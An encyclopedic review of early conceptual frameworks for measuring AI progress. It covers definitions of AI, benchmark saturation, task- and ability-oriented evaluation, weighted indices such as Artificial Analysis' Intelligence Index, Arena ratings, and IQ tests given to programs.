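# Early conceptual frameworks for modeling and measuring AI progress

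## What measuring AI progress requires

Measuring progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means establishing how much more AI systems can do now than at some earlier date, what resources the improvement took, and how fast it is likely to continue. The usual method is to give successive systems the same test and compare the results. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) points out that companies use such tests to decide what to deploy and that regulators also draw on them. Between 1985 and 2019, a fairly small number of researchers, most of them computer scientists, worked on what these comparisons leave out. They looked for ways to estimate a system's general abilities, rate the difficulty of problems on a scale, count the resources used to get a result, and model how progress unfolds.

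### The basic terms

A spam filter illustrates the basic terms. The filter is a *system*, and its *task* is to sort incoming mail into wanted and unwanted. A task is a defined piece of work with a way of scoring how well a system does it. To compare filters from several makers, an office could collect 1,000 messages, ask people to label each one, and give a filter one point each time it agrees with the label. The fixed set of messages and the scoring rule together form a *benchmark*, and a filter that earns 950 points has a *score* of 950 out of 1,000. The *state of the art* is the best score any system has reached so far. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train the filter on example messages or to run it afterwards.

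*Ability* is a harder notion. It is a property of a system that helps it do well across a range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Two filters might both score 950, but one that works by understanding what a message is about could probably also separate complaints from orders, while one that looks for suspicious words could not. The office can read the score directly from the benchmark, but it has to infer the ability and can get it wrong.

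Even plainer terms such as "system" and "state of the art" need careful definition. A definition of "system" must settle whether it includes the software that connects a model to a test, because that software can change the score. The AGI Society, a research association, reported an example in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments. It scored 62.7% through the testers' standard software and 99.9% through software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. "State of the art" is also ambiguous, because the best result on an ordinary computer can differ from the best result on the world's largest cluster. For that reason, Brundage (2015) recommended speaking of "states of the art" in *Modeling Progress in AI*.

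### Two definitions of AI

What counts as progress in AI depends on how AI is defined. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016), a survey of testing methods, compares two definitions by founders of the field. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as the science of getting machines to perform tasks "that would require intelligence if done by" humans. John McCarthy defined it as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". The two definitions sound alike, but they differ greatly for anyone measuring AI progress.

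In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 a program beat one of the strongest players of Go, a board game that took computers far longer to master. In 2025 the language model GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it was human. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it. When the AGI Society described the proof that month, it was still under independent scrutiny. All of these tasks take intelligence when a person does them, so under Minsky's definition they all count, the last only if the proof holds, and progress has been rapid.

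Under McCarthy's definition, the same record also raises the question, each time, of whether the machine that did the task was any more intelligent than the one before. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that chess programs played at grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". On this view, intelligence consists of mechanisms, and if a program needs vastly more calculation than a person, its designers have not yet found the mechanism the person uses. McCarthy compared competitive computer chess to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races.

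McCarthy's remarks on IQ tests show the main difference between his definition and Minsky's. A child who can repeat a long string of digits tends to do well on other intellectual tests, but the same feat is trivial for a computer and is no evidence of its other abilities. With the phrase "if done by" humans, Minsky relies on the fact that abilities tend to go together in people, which is not guaranteed in a machine. Under McCarthy's definition, progress remains uncertain until there is evidence of how a machine achieves its scores. McCarthy added that most researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, so nobody could predict when human-level AI would come.

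This position was easier to hold about programs that did one thing. Today's language models do many things that nobody specifically trained them to do. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that by reasonable standards these models do have human-level intelligence. Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not by itself entail general intelligence. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet, or use huge amounts of computing power on the simplest query. McCarthy made almost the same complaint about computer chess, and it still stands even though newer systems are less narrow.

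### The AI effect

A second difficulty is that the list of tasks thought to need intelligence keeps changing. Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop regarding it as AI, a pattern called the *AI effect*. For example, few people today would call their spam filter intelligent.

Rapaport's *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* includes a 1971 remark, credited to Bertram Raphael, that AI is a collective name for problems "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". Rapaport notes that a solved problem is therefore no longer AI. The best-known version of this observation, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually attributed to McCarthy. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, could trace that attribution back only to October 2011, after McCarthy's death. A later wording of Minsky's definition, which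 Maloof (2015) dates to 1988 in *Mark's Fav Definitions of AI*, refers to things "that people consider to require intelligence", so what counts as AI can change as people's views change.

Raising the standard for intelligence after a machine meets it can look like moving the goalposts. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, the achievement "barely made the news", according to a remark quoted in Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025). But the shift can also be a fair correction. Hernández-Orallo calls it an anomaly of the field that its products solve the tasks "without featuring intelligence", and if massive search turns out to be enough to play chess well, researchers have learned something about what chess requires. AI100's *Defining AI* (2016) avoids the dispute by placing the pocket calculator and the human brain on the same spectrum, where they differ in scale, speed,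 autonomy and generality.

If a list of tasks for measuring AI progress drops each item once a machine masters it, only unsolved problems remain, and anyone who judges by that list will always find that nothing has been achieved. Judgments made after the results are in can also overstate progress. According to Musser, the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after every advance, whereas the leading laboratories now try to collapse it. In September 2026, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president said much the same. As the AGI Society observed, neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. A benchmark guards against both errors because its makers settle the problems and the scoring rule before the results come in.

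### Why the curves break

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best systems when their scores get close to the maximum. Suppose the two best spam filters now score 990 and 993 out of 1,000. With so few errors, chance differences in which messages were included in the test move a score by roughly three points either way, so the comparison no longer shows which filter is better. When the best filters scored 900 and 950, the gap was several times larger than chance would produce.

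*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, an analysis of 60 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top systems from one another. Others have used the word for near-human performance or for reaching a fixed ceiling. Those are different conditions. For example, two systems can both outperform humans and still have clearly different scores. If the benchmark was a valid test of the task, saturation can mean that the task is solved.

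*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that a benchmark stops distinguishing between systems on its easy problems first. For example, once every spam filter catches the crude lottery scams, those messages add the same amount to every score. If all the filters get the same 950 messages right on a test of 1,000, only the other 50 affect the comparison.

When a benchmark no longer separates the best systems, researchers build a harder one. GLUE, a 2018 collection of tests of English comprehension, gave way to SuperGLUE in 2019. MMLU-Pro followed after the best scores bunched together on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. LiveBench uses recent questions, which systems are less likely to have seen in training, and Humanity's Last Exam uses deliberately difficult questions written by experts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that these designs pursue different goals and do not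 share one difficulty scale, which matters for anyone graphing progress across them.

Replacing a benchmark with a harder one breaks the progress curve. A filter that scored 99% on an old set of messages might score 70% on a new, harder set. Plotting both scores on one line shows a collapse, even though the filter hasn't changed. Separate lines avoid this, but they don't show whether a rise from 70 to 80 on the new set is a bigger advance than the earlier rise from 90 to 95 on the old one. Running old filters on the new set helps connect the lines, if those filters still exist. The same problem arises when comparing a single system's scores on different benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but the difference between those scores isn't meaningful. Many people suspect that benchmarks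 now lose their usefulness faster than they used to. *EvalSafetyGap* treats this as an open empirical question that would take dated score histories and an agreed measure of usefulness to settle.

### Counting progress and explaining it

Solving the score problem would still leave the questions of what should count as progress and what drives it, which the early authors tried to keep separate.

Measuring progress is difficult even for the spam filter. If its errors fall from 100 per 1,000 messages to 50, we could say that it improved by five percentage points or that it became twice as good. We also have to decide whether the gain counts in full if the new filter needs a hundred times the compute, or an engineer to tune it for each office. Explaining the gain is a separate task, since errors may have fallen because of a better method, faster machines, more labeled messages or a larger team.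 Compute matters to both tasks, as a resource to weigh against the result and as a cause of it, which is one reason discussions of AI progress so easily shift from measuring to explaining. In *Mapping Intelligence*, which proposed an atlas of natural and artificial minds, Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues called the pace and direction of AI progress "largely unassessed".

In 2015, Brundage criticized the literature on testing AI as "static" because its tests measured a particular system or capability at one moment and did not show how the field had got there or where it might go next. Forecasting needs a dynamic model, one that includes time or some measure of the effort people put in.

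Whether a model of progress is based on time or effort can change its predictions. In an invented example, the best filter makes 100 errors per 1,000 messages in 2010, 50 in 2012 and 25 in 2014, and its developers have spent a total of 10, 20 and 40 engineer-years by those dates. A static evaluation in 2014 gives the filter 975 points, which is correct but doesn't help predict 2020. In a model based on time, errors halve every two years, which gives about 3 errors in 2020. In a model based on effort, errors equal 1,000 divided by the engineer-years spent. If the company stops hiring in 2014 and its team continues at 10 engineer-years a year, the total reaches 100 by 2020, which gives 10 errors. Both models fit the figures up to 2014 perfectly, and their predictions differ only when total effort stops doubling every two years.

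That is also why forecasts based on time alone often work. Brundage acknowledged that a simple exponential trend fits many technologies surprisingly well, and when effort grows steadily, time is a decent proxy for it. The complaint seems right about the testing literature, but it would be too harsh on the early work as a whole, which includes a dynamic model thirty years older than Brundage's paper.

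### The main proposals, 1985 to 2019

- 1985: Ray Solomonoff models how fast AI would advance once machines joined the research community that improves them.
- 1998: José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado propose the C-test, which grades letter puzzles by a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.
- 2003: Hassan Masum and colleagues propose the Turing Ratio, which expresses a machine's performance relative to a human's.
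- 2007: Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as performance across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.
- 2010: Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe design a universal test for agents of any level and speed.
- 2013: Katja Grace estimates how much better algorithms contributed to progress in several fields, compared with better hardware.
- 2014: Hernández-Orallo circulates the first version of the survey that separates testing for tasks from testing for abilities.
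- 2015: Brundage calls for dynamic models of progress.
- 2016: Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues apply item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, to machine learning.
- 2017: Joel Hestness and colleagues find that the error of neural networks falls predictably as training data grow.
- 2018: Bhatnagar and colleagues propose the atlas of intelligence; Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose counting data, compute and human labor alongside scores; Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez chart the growth of compute behind landmark systems.
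- 2019: François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and publishes the first ARC benchmark to test it.

A later measure has *adopted* an early idea if it uses the idea and either cites the early work or shares an author with it. It has *independently reached* the idea if it uses it without either link. Researchers also pick up ideas in conversation and at conferences, so "independently reached" means only that no link is on record, and the early work may still have had an influence.

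## Scoring systems on tasks

Most AI research relies on *task-oriented evaluation*, which means judging a system by its score on the tasks its designers built it for. A system built for several tasks gets several scores, and researchers must choose a rule for combining them before they can say that it beats a rival or has improved. Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, examined this choice in a 2014 lecture and published the finished version as *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016).

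### Averages, worst cases and best cases

In Hernández-Orallo's notation, π is the system and M is the set of problems, each of them written μ. R(π, μ) is the result that the system gets on one problem, say 1 for a message that the filter sorts correctly and 0 for one that it gets wrong. Each problem also has a weight, p(μ), which can stand for how often the problem comes up in practice. The weights add up to 1. The system's overall score is then

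Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where the sum runs over every problem in M. The E stands for expected value. Many systems answer differently from one run to the next, so the formula uses the result a system would get on average over many attempts. For a filter tested on 1,000 equally weighted messages, Φ is simply the share of messages it sorts correctly.

There are other ways to combine results. The worst case is the system's lowest expected result on any problem in M, and the best case is its highest. These rules can disagree about which system is better. Suppose two systems each play two games, with a maximum of 100 points per game:

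| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| System B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

System A has the higher average, but system B has the better worst-case score. The right scoring rule depends on how serious a bad result would be. If the games were two kinds of medical scan, a score of 10 on one of them would rule out A regardless of its average. Someone who needs a program for only one game, and can choose the game, should compare the systems' best scores.

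The average itself depends on p. If Game 1 has weight w, A's average is 90w + 10(1 − w), while B's stays at 45. The two are equal when w is 0.4375, so anyone who thinks Game 1 makes up less than about 44% of the job should prefer B on the same results.

The results also have to be in comparable units. If the maximum score is 1 point in one game and 10,000 in the other, the second game largely determines the total. That is fine if a point is worth one euro in both games. Otherwise the evaluator has to rescale the scores, and the choice of scale is another judgment that can change the ranking.

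Under the conditions of the no-free-lunch theorems, every method does equally well on average over all possible problems, which might seem to make all such comparisons pointless. Hernández-Orallo replies that these conditions are implausible, since they require M to contain every possible problem and each problem to be about as likely as its opposite. For a spam filter, a lottery scam would have to be as likely to be wanted mail as unwanted. Real mail has regularities, so one filter can be better than another, though only for a particular choice of p.

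### Judges, problem sets and opponents

An analyst can work out R for a few simple systems by studying their programs. Most AI systems are too complicated for that, so evaluators have to test their behavior. Hernández-Orallo sorts these tests into three kinds: human discrimination, problem benchmarks and peer confrontation.

In *human discrimination*, people do the judging, as in the Turing test. At a 2014 event organized by the University of Reading, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges (33%) in five-minute typed conversations that it was human. The pass mark was more than 30%, so 10 judges was the minimum, and the organizer, Kevin Warwick, announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. Hernández-Orallo called the publicity "preposterous" because the result was no better than those of earlier contests. The main problem is that the judges assess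 how human a machine seems, which a stricter pass mark would not have changed. A chatbot can seem human by using evasions and jokes, and a very capable machine would fail if it wrote nothing like a person.

The method makes more sense when the goal is to seem human. BotPrize, a contest that began in 2008, rewards the program that plays a shooting game most like a person. The judges play in the same match, and it is hard for them to study an opponent's behavior while trying to survive. In 2014 the organizers added a second panel that rated the players from recordings.

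*Problem benchmarks* are the kind of test in the spam example. Hernández-Orallo's main example is the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets that machine learning researchers use to compare algorithms. Its weakness is that anyone can study the problems beforehand and choose which results to report.

In *peer confrontation*, systems play against each other. The General Game Playing competition has run since 2005, and its entrants see the rules of a game only when play begins, so a pure chess program is no use there. The same formula applies if each opponent counts as a problem, so a system with nine rivals faces nine problems. But the result depends on which systems enter, and the winner of a weak field could be worse than a system that loses in a strong one.

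Rating systems such as Elo, which chess uses, can link one year's competition to the next if some players enter both. Hernández-Orallo therefore suggested keeping all the old entrants, but new programs may then specialize in beating old, bad ones. Luck matters too, since organizers generally name a champion without testing whether the margin of victory could be due to chance.

### The big switch and the chosen datasets

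If a company published its 1,000 test messages with their labels, a programmer could write a filter that stores them all and looks up the label for each one. The filter would score 1,000 out of 1,000 but be useless on new mail. A program that identifies the problem and runs a stored solution for it is called a *big switch*. The stored solutions can be sophisticated, as in a robot that tells a chessboard from a bridge table and starts the matching program. In 2003, a big-switch program of under 1,000 lines did respectably even on IQ tests.

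*Evaluation overfitting* is the broader problem, and it can happen without any intention to cheat. A team runs its filter on the benchmark, looks at the errors, adjusts the filter and runs it again. After a hundred rounds, the filter works better on those 1,000 messages than on mail in general. Hernández-Orallo concludes that "these benchmarks actually evaluate the researchers, not their systems", since the researchers did the learning and built what they learned into the program. By the same reasoning, IBM's team beat Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer, Deep Blue.

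The choice of datasets from the UCI repository adds another distortion. A typical paper tests a new algorithm on 10 or 20 of them. If a new method and an old one each win on 50 out of 100 datasets, a researcher who reports 20 of them, 15 of which the new method won, can show a 75% success rate without any false numbers. When researchers pick the problems on which they test their own method, the average they present can amount to a best case. They also pick the rival algorithms and often spend little time tuning them.

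Statistical tests don't detect bias in the choice of datasets, because they take the chosen datasets as given. Researchers often repeat the experiment ten times on each dataset, which reduces the noise but gives no information about the datasets they left out. Hernández-Orallo points out that testing 200 datasets once would be more informative than testing 20 ten times. Researchers repeat experiments partly because it takes less work than preparing new data.

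One remedy is a *problem generator*, a program that makes new problems on demand, either by varying real ones or by following a set of rules. A lookup table doesn't help with newly generated messages. Making the problems realistic is difficult, and a careless generator will produce messages that nobody would send.

Another remedy is to keep the problems secret until the test, as publishers of professional IQ tests do. Hernández-Orallo would also keep them secret afterwards, so that evaluators can measure progress directly by giving later systems the same problems. But outsiders can't check a secret test for wrong labels or unfair questions.

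The third remedy is better sampling. Testing a system on only the most heavily weighted problems is efficient, but developers can predict which problems will be used and will prepare for them. An evaluator could instead group similar problems, test a few from each group, and weight each group's result by the group's size. Matching the difficulty of the problems to the system also helps, and item response theory can be used to estimate that difficulty. In 2016 Hernández-Orallo found no AI benchmark that adjusted its questions to the system being tested.

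### Comparing machines with people

Hernández-Orallo describes a five-level scale that compares a system's performance on a task with people's, which a raw score such as 950 out of 1,000 doesn't do. A system is *sub-human* at a task if it does worse than most people, *par-human* if it does about as well as most, *super-human* if it beats most, and *strong super-human* if it beats everyone. It is *optimal* if no system could do better. On this scale, calculation became super-human in the nineteenth century, noughts and crosses became optimal in the 1960s, and chess became super-human in the 1990s.

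The levels make very different tasks comparable, but they are coarse. Once a program beats every human, further progress doesn't change its level until it is optimal, and for most tasks nobody knows what optimal performance would be.

Hassan Masum and colleagues' *Turing ratio* replaces the levels with a number. In Hernández-Orallo's account, the median human scores zero, super-human performance is positive and sub-human performance is negative. One way to get such a scale is to take the logarithm of the ratio between a system's performance and the median human's. If the median office worker sorts 200 messages an hour and a filter sorts 200,000, the ratio is 1,000 and its base-10 logarithm is 3. A prototype that sorts 20 an hour would score −1.

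The score depends heavily on whether one counts correct answers or errors. Suppose the median worker sorts 95% of messages correctly and the filter 99.9%. Comparing correct answers gives a ratio of about 1.05 and a logarithm of 0.02, which makes the filter look barely better than a person. Comparing errors gives a ratio of 50 and a logarithm of 1.7, because the worker makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 messages and the filter makes one.

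A program's score also depends on which people it is compared with. The median adult plays chess badly or not at all, while the median tournament player is very strong, so a middling chess program could score well above or well below zero. Hernández-Orallo advises evaluators to state how they select the people in a comparison and what instructions they give them.

### When a task score is enough

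Task scores are still useful despite these problems. Hernández-Orallo argues that they are the right measure for specialized systems, including those in engineering, medicine and the military. A hospital that buys a program to read chest scans needs to know its error rate on scans like the hospital's own, and gains little from knowing whether it could learn unrelated tasks. Similarly, McCarthy's complaint that chess programs substitute calculation for understanding is no reason for a player who wants a game analyzed to reject them. Even a big switch can be good engineering if the problems are few and all known in advance.

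The defense holds as long as M and p match the real work. A spam filter's score becomes less meaningful when spammers change their methods. A general assistant may have no fixed M, since users give it jobs its designers never listed. Hernández-Orallo also doubted that any task-oriented test could show whether current AI systems were more intelligent than older ones.

### Weighted averages in 2026

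Today's language models are general assistants, but one prominent summary of their performance is still a weighted average of task scores. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each contribute 25%. With the launch of version 5 in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the leader on each test:

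| Test | What the model does | Weight | Leader in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week business projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (rating of 1,812) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
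| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not guessing | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-written exam questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

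The weights correspond to Hernández-Orallo's p, and they matter as much here as they did with the two games. The firm's weights are one reasonable choice among many. Opus 5.5 led the whole index with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57. Moving FrontierCode's 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would add about 3.2 points to GPT-6 Astra and 2.0 to Opus 5.5, which is enough to cancel Opus 5.5's one-point lead.

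AA-Briefcase uses language models to compare models' work and bases its ratings on those comparisons, which makes it a form of peer confrontation. To make the ratings comparable with the other scores it averages, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,812 becomes 0.656 and, with a weight of 15%, adds 9.8 points to the index. A different divisor would change how many points the same lead in ratings adds to the index.

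Some benchmarks that average scores across tasks also let a single failure reduce a task's score to zero. A GDP.pdf task has about 13 criteria, and a model gets credit only if its answer meets all of them. If a model met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about a third of the tasks. FrontierCode and AutomationBench-AA likewise give zero for certain failures, however good the rest of the work is. These rules suit jobs where one serious mistake, such as a wrong clause in a contract, spoils the result.

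Artificial Analysis now also uses versions of the early remedies. Tests with secret problems or answers make up 60% of its index. The firm also samples CritPt's physics questions by difficulty, dropping 30 of the 70 because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts. This makes the leading models easier to tell apart.

Changing an index's tests also breaks the progress curve, as replacing a benchmark does. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 66 for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and gave the same model 53 later that month on version 4.3 of its index. In November, its successor, Fable 5.2, came first among 74 models on version 5 with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Comparing only the 66 and the 65 would suggest that Anthropic's models had got slightly worse.

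Raschka (2026) lists index scores in a gallery of language model designs and stores the versions separately for this reason. Raschka also warns that a difference in score doesn't show which design choice caused it, because training data, tools and computing time all affect the result. A high average also doesn't guarantee competence at a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met its standard for employees, including the two that led Epoch's composite index.

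### Ratings from human votes

Arena, a website formerly known as LMArena, combines human discrimination with peer confrontation. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and votes cast after that don't count toward the ranking, according to Contrary Research. By November 22, 2026, Arena had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text ranking (Arena, 2026).

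Arena turns the votes into ratings with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each vote as a match and assumes the chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two ratings. On the scale used in chess, a model rated d points above its opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives about 64%.

Visitors to Arena write the requests, so developers can't store the answers in advance, and the "big switch" approach is of little use. Arena also still lists models as old as LLaMA 13B, in line with Hernández-Orallo's recommendation to keep old entrants. But nobody chooses the task distribution p, which depends on what people happen to ask and can drift as the visitors change. A single rating also hides cases where voters prefer one model for poems and another for code. Developers can still overfit by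 training a model toward the style that voters like, whether or not its answers are more accurate.

Arena and Artificial Analysis rank different models first. Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index but was eighth on Arena, with 1,502 points. Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena with 1,527, but had 60 points on the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), five fewer than Fable 5.2. The two rankings measure different things. Arena presents its text ranking as a guide to everyday chat, while coding and science make up half of the Intelligence Index. The 25-point gap on Arena is also small despite the difference in rank. On the scale used for chess ratings, it means that voters would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon's answer to Fable 5.2's about 54 times in 100.

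## Scoring systems by ability

The Intelligence Index records how models did on particular tests, and Arena's ratings record how they did on particular visitors' requests. Neither shows how a model will do on work unlike those tests or requests. In *ability-oriented evaluation*, evaluators try to find this out by estimating a system's abilities, using tasks only as measuring instruments. Hernández-Orallo argued for this approach in the second half of the 2016 survey, but acknowledged that it was far less mature than task-oriented evaluation.

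### The argument for measuring abilities

The argument runs as follows:

1. General systems face tasks that nobody has tested them on.
2. A score on one task does not carry over to a different task.
3. Abilities explain how well a system does across many tasks.
4. Evaluators of general systems should therefore measure abilities.

In 2016, general-purpose AI systems were mostly hypothetical. Hernández-Orallo's examples were assistants, artificial pets and robots that users would adapt to their own tasks. By 2023, *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo) could describe systems in daily use. ChatGPT could write a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play, and no evaluator can list every such request in advance.

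Game-playing programs are good evidence that scores do not carry over from one set of tasks to another. According to Hernández-Orallo, many strong entrants in the General Game Playing competition would be helpless at the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tasks for language models, includes medical questions but covers far fewer situations than a general medical assistant would meet.

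A score on one task doesn't by itself show how well a system will do on others. The literal claim that scores don't generalize is too strong, because if they never predicted performance on other tasks, the tasks would have nothing in common and there would be no ability to measure.

The premise that abilities explain performance is empirical. Wang and colleagues cite a *factor analysis* of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks. This statistical method looks for a few underlying variables behind the correlations among many scores. Three factors, which the analysts identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling, accounted for a large share of the differences between models. That is decent evidence for the tasks in the sample, but it can't show whether the same factors predict results on other tasks, which is the more important question.

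Wang and colleagues are more confident, and they claim more than the concept of an ability can support. They write that if an AI system proved excellent at communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving, evaluators could predict that it would do well as a medical assistant, even in kinds of medical practice that don't exist yet.

### What an ability is

Hernández-Orallo adds that an ability must be necessary for the tasks in its range, not just helpful, though it need not be sufficient. Driving requires spatial ability, but someone with excellent spatial ability who has never learned what a red light means can't drive safely. Similarly, a medical assistant could have every ability that Wang and colleagues name and still fail because it doesn't know how a particular hospital orders blood tests. A low ability score is therefore a better reason to reject a system than a high score is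 to trust it.

Hernández-Orallo calls an ability "necessary" for a task if performance is worse without it, which is a weaker condition than the word suggests. The abilities a task requires also depend on how the system performs it. Human players need some understanding of chess to play it well, while Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by calculation. This dependence causes most of the problems with testing machines on human tests.

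A task is an *instrument* that an evaluator can administer and score, while an ability is a *construct*, a concept that researchers define and then infer from the scores. In the spam filter example, the 1,000 labeled messages are the instrument, and understanding what a message is about is the construct.

The planning competition is a hard case for this distinction. Its entrants are programs that work out sequences of actions to reach a goal in a variety of problems. Planning is useful far beyond these problems, so the competition looks like a test of an ability. Hernández-Orallo objects that the programs never have to determine when planning is required, because every problem in the competition is a planning problem. When a planner is later built into an application, the researchers decide that planning will help. For these programs, planning is "not a resource of the system, but the very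 goal".

Suppose an office robot uses the winning planner and has three parcels to deliver, one of them to a building that closes at noon. If its engineers did not connect the planner to deliveries, the robot may visit that building last and find it locked. A test of planning as an ability would have to mix planning problems with others and leave the system to work out which are which. The objection seems right, but the competition still tests part of an ability, which is more general than testing one task.

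### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model

Anyone who wants to measure abilities first needs a list of them, and the best-developed list describes people. *Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory* combines work by the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It rests on about a century of factor analysis of human test results and arranges abilities in three layers:

- At the top is general intelligence, or *g*, which plays some part in all cognitive tasks.
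- In the middle are broad abilities. They include fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge), short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed.
- At the bottom are narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning or remembering arbitrary pairs of items.

Versions of the model divide the middle layer into different numbers of broad abilities. Hernández-Orallo's diagram has ten. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a table by the psychologist Kevin McGrew has 16, including smell and touch, with more than 80 narrow abilities beneath them.

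Hernández-Orallo observed that the chapters of an AI textbook roughly match some of the broad abilities. Automated reasoning resembles fluid intelligence, the use of knowledge resembles crystallized intelligence, and natural language processing resembles reading and writing. Research on perception covers the visual and auditory abilities. However, machine learning involves several abilities, and reaction time has no chapter of its own.

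The resemblance is also only in the names. Psychologists put *g* at the top because people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on the others. AI researchers spent decades building separate programs for separate subfields, and a program that was excellent at reasoning could have no vision at all. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) wrote in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that it was unclear whether a general factor exists for machines.

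### IQ tests for machines

Psychologists already have tests for abilities, so an obvious way to score a machine's abilities is to give it those tests. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, suggested in 1973 that researchers build a single program to take a standard intelligence test. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Bringsjord and Schimanski, 2003) turned his suggestion into a definition of the field, *Psychometric AI*.

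Bringsjord and Schimanski first defined AI as the field devoted to building systems that score well on intelligence tests. They called this definition inadequate and replaced it with a broader one, which requires a system to achieve at least "solid performance on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability". These include tests of artistic and literary creativity and of mechanical ability. Their example was PERI, a robot in their laboratory. Hernández-Orallo notes that Psychometric AI is a program for what to build and doesn't adapt any test for machines.

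In February 2011 IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, beat human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, responded with a challenge. The journal's editorial board and members of the International Society for Intelligence Research would put together a unique battery of tests and give Watson an IQ score. At the lower of the challenge's two levels, programmers could see the types of test beforehand. At the higher level they could not, and only a computer that passed it "could be said to be truly intelligent". Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

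*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) described a program of about 960 lines that answered typed IQ questions. Pritika Sanghi wrote it as a third-year undergraduate project, in a quarter of a semester's work. The program looked for keywords to identify the type of question, then applied a fixed method for that type. For example, if it found "number" and "sequence", it checked the numbers for a few standard patterns, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio or a Fibonacci series, and calculated the next term. For word puzzles, it searched a list of 25,143 words. Asked for two letters that complete "ma", "fa" and "chara", it could try every pair until it reached "de".

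Modern IQ scales set the adult average at 100. The program averaged 96.27 on twelve published tests and scored above 100 on eight of them, with a best result of 112.5.

The scores varied widely around the average. Nine were between 95 and 112.5, and the other three were 84, 60 and 59. Sanghi and Dowe found that the program did well on tests that focus on mathematics and pattern recognition and badly on those that depend on general knowledge and language. A person retyped most of the questions into a format the program could read. The program could not handle many types of question, including picture puzzles and odd-one-out. For each such question with *n* options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/*n* of a point, the average result of guessing.

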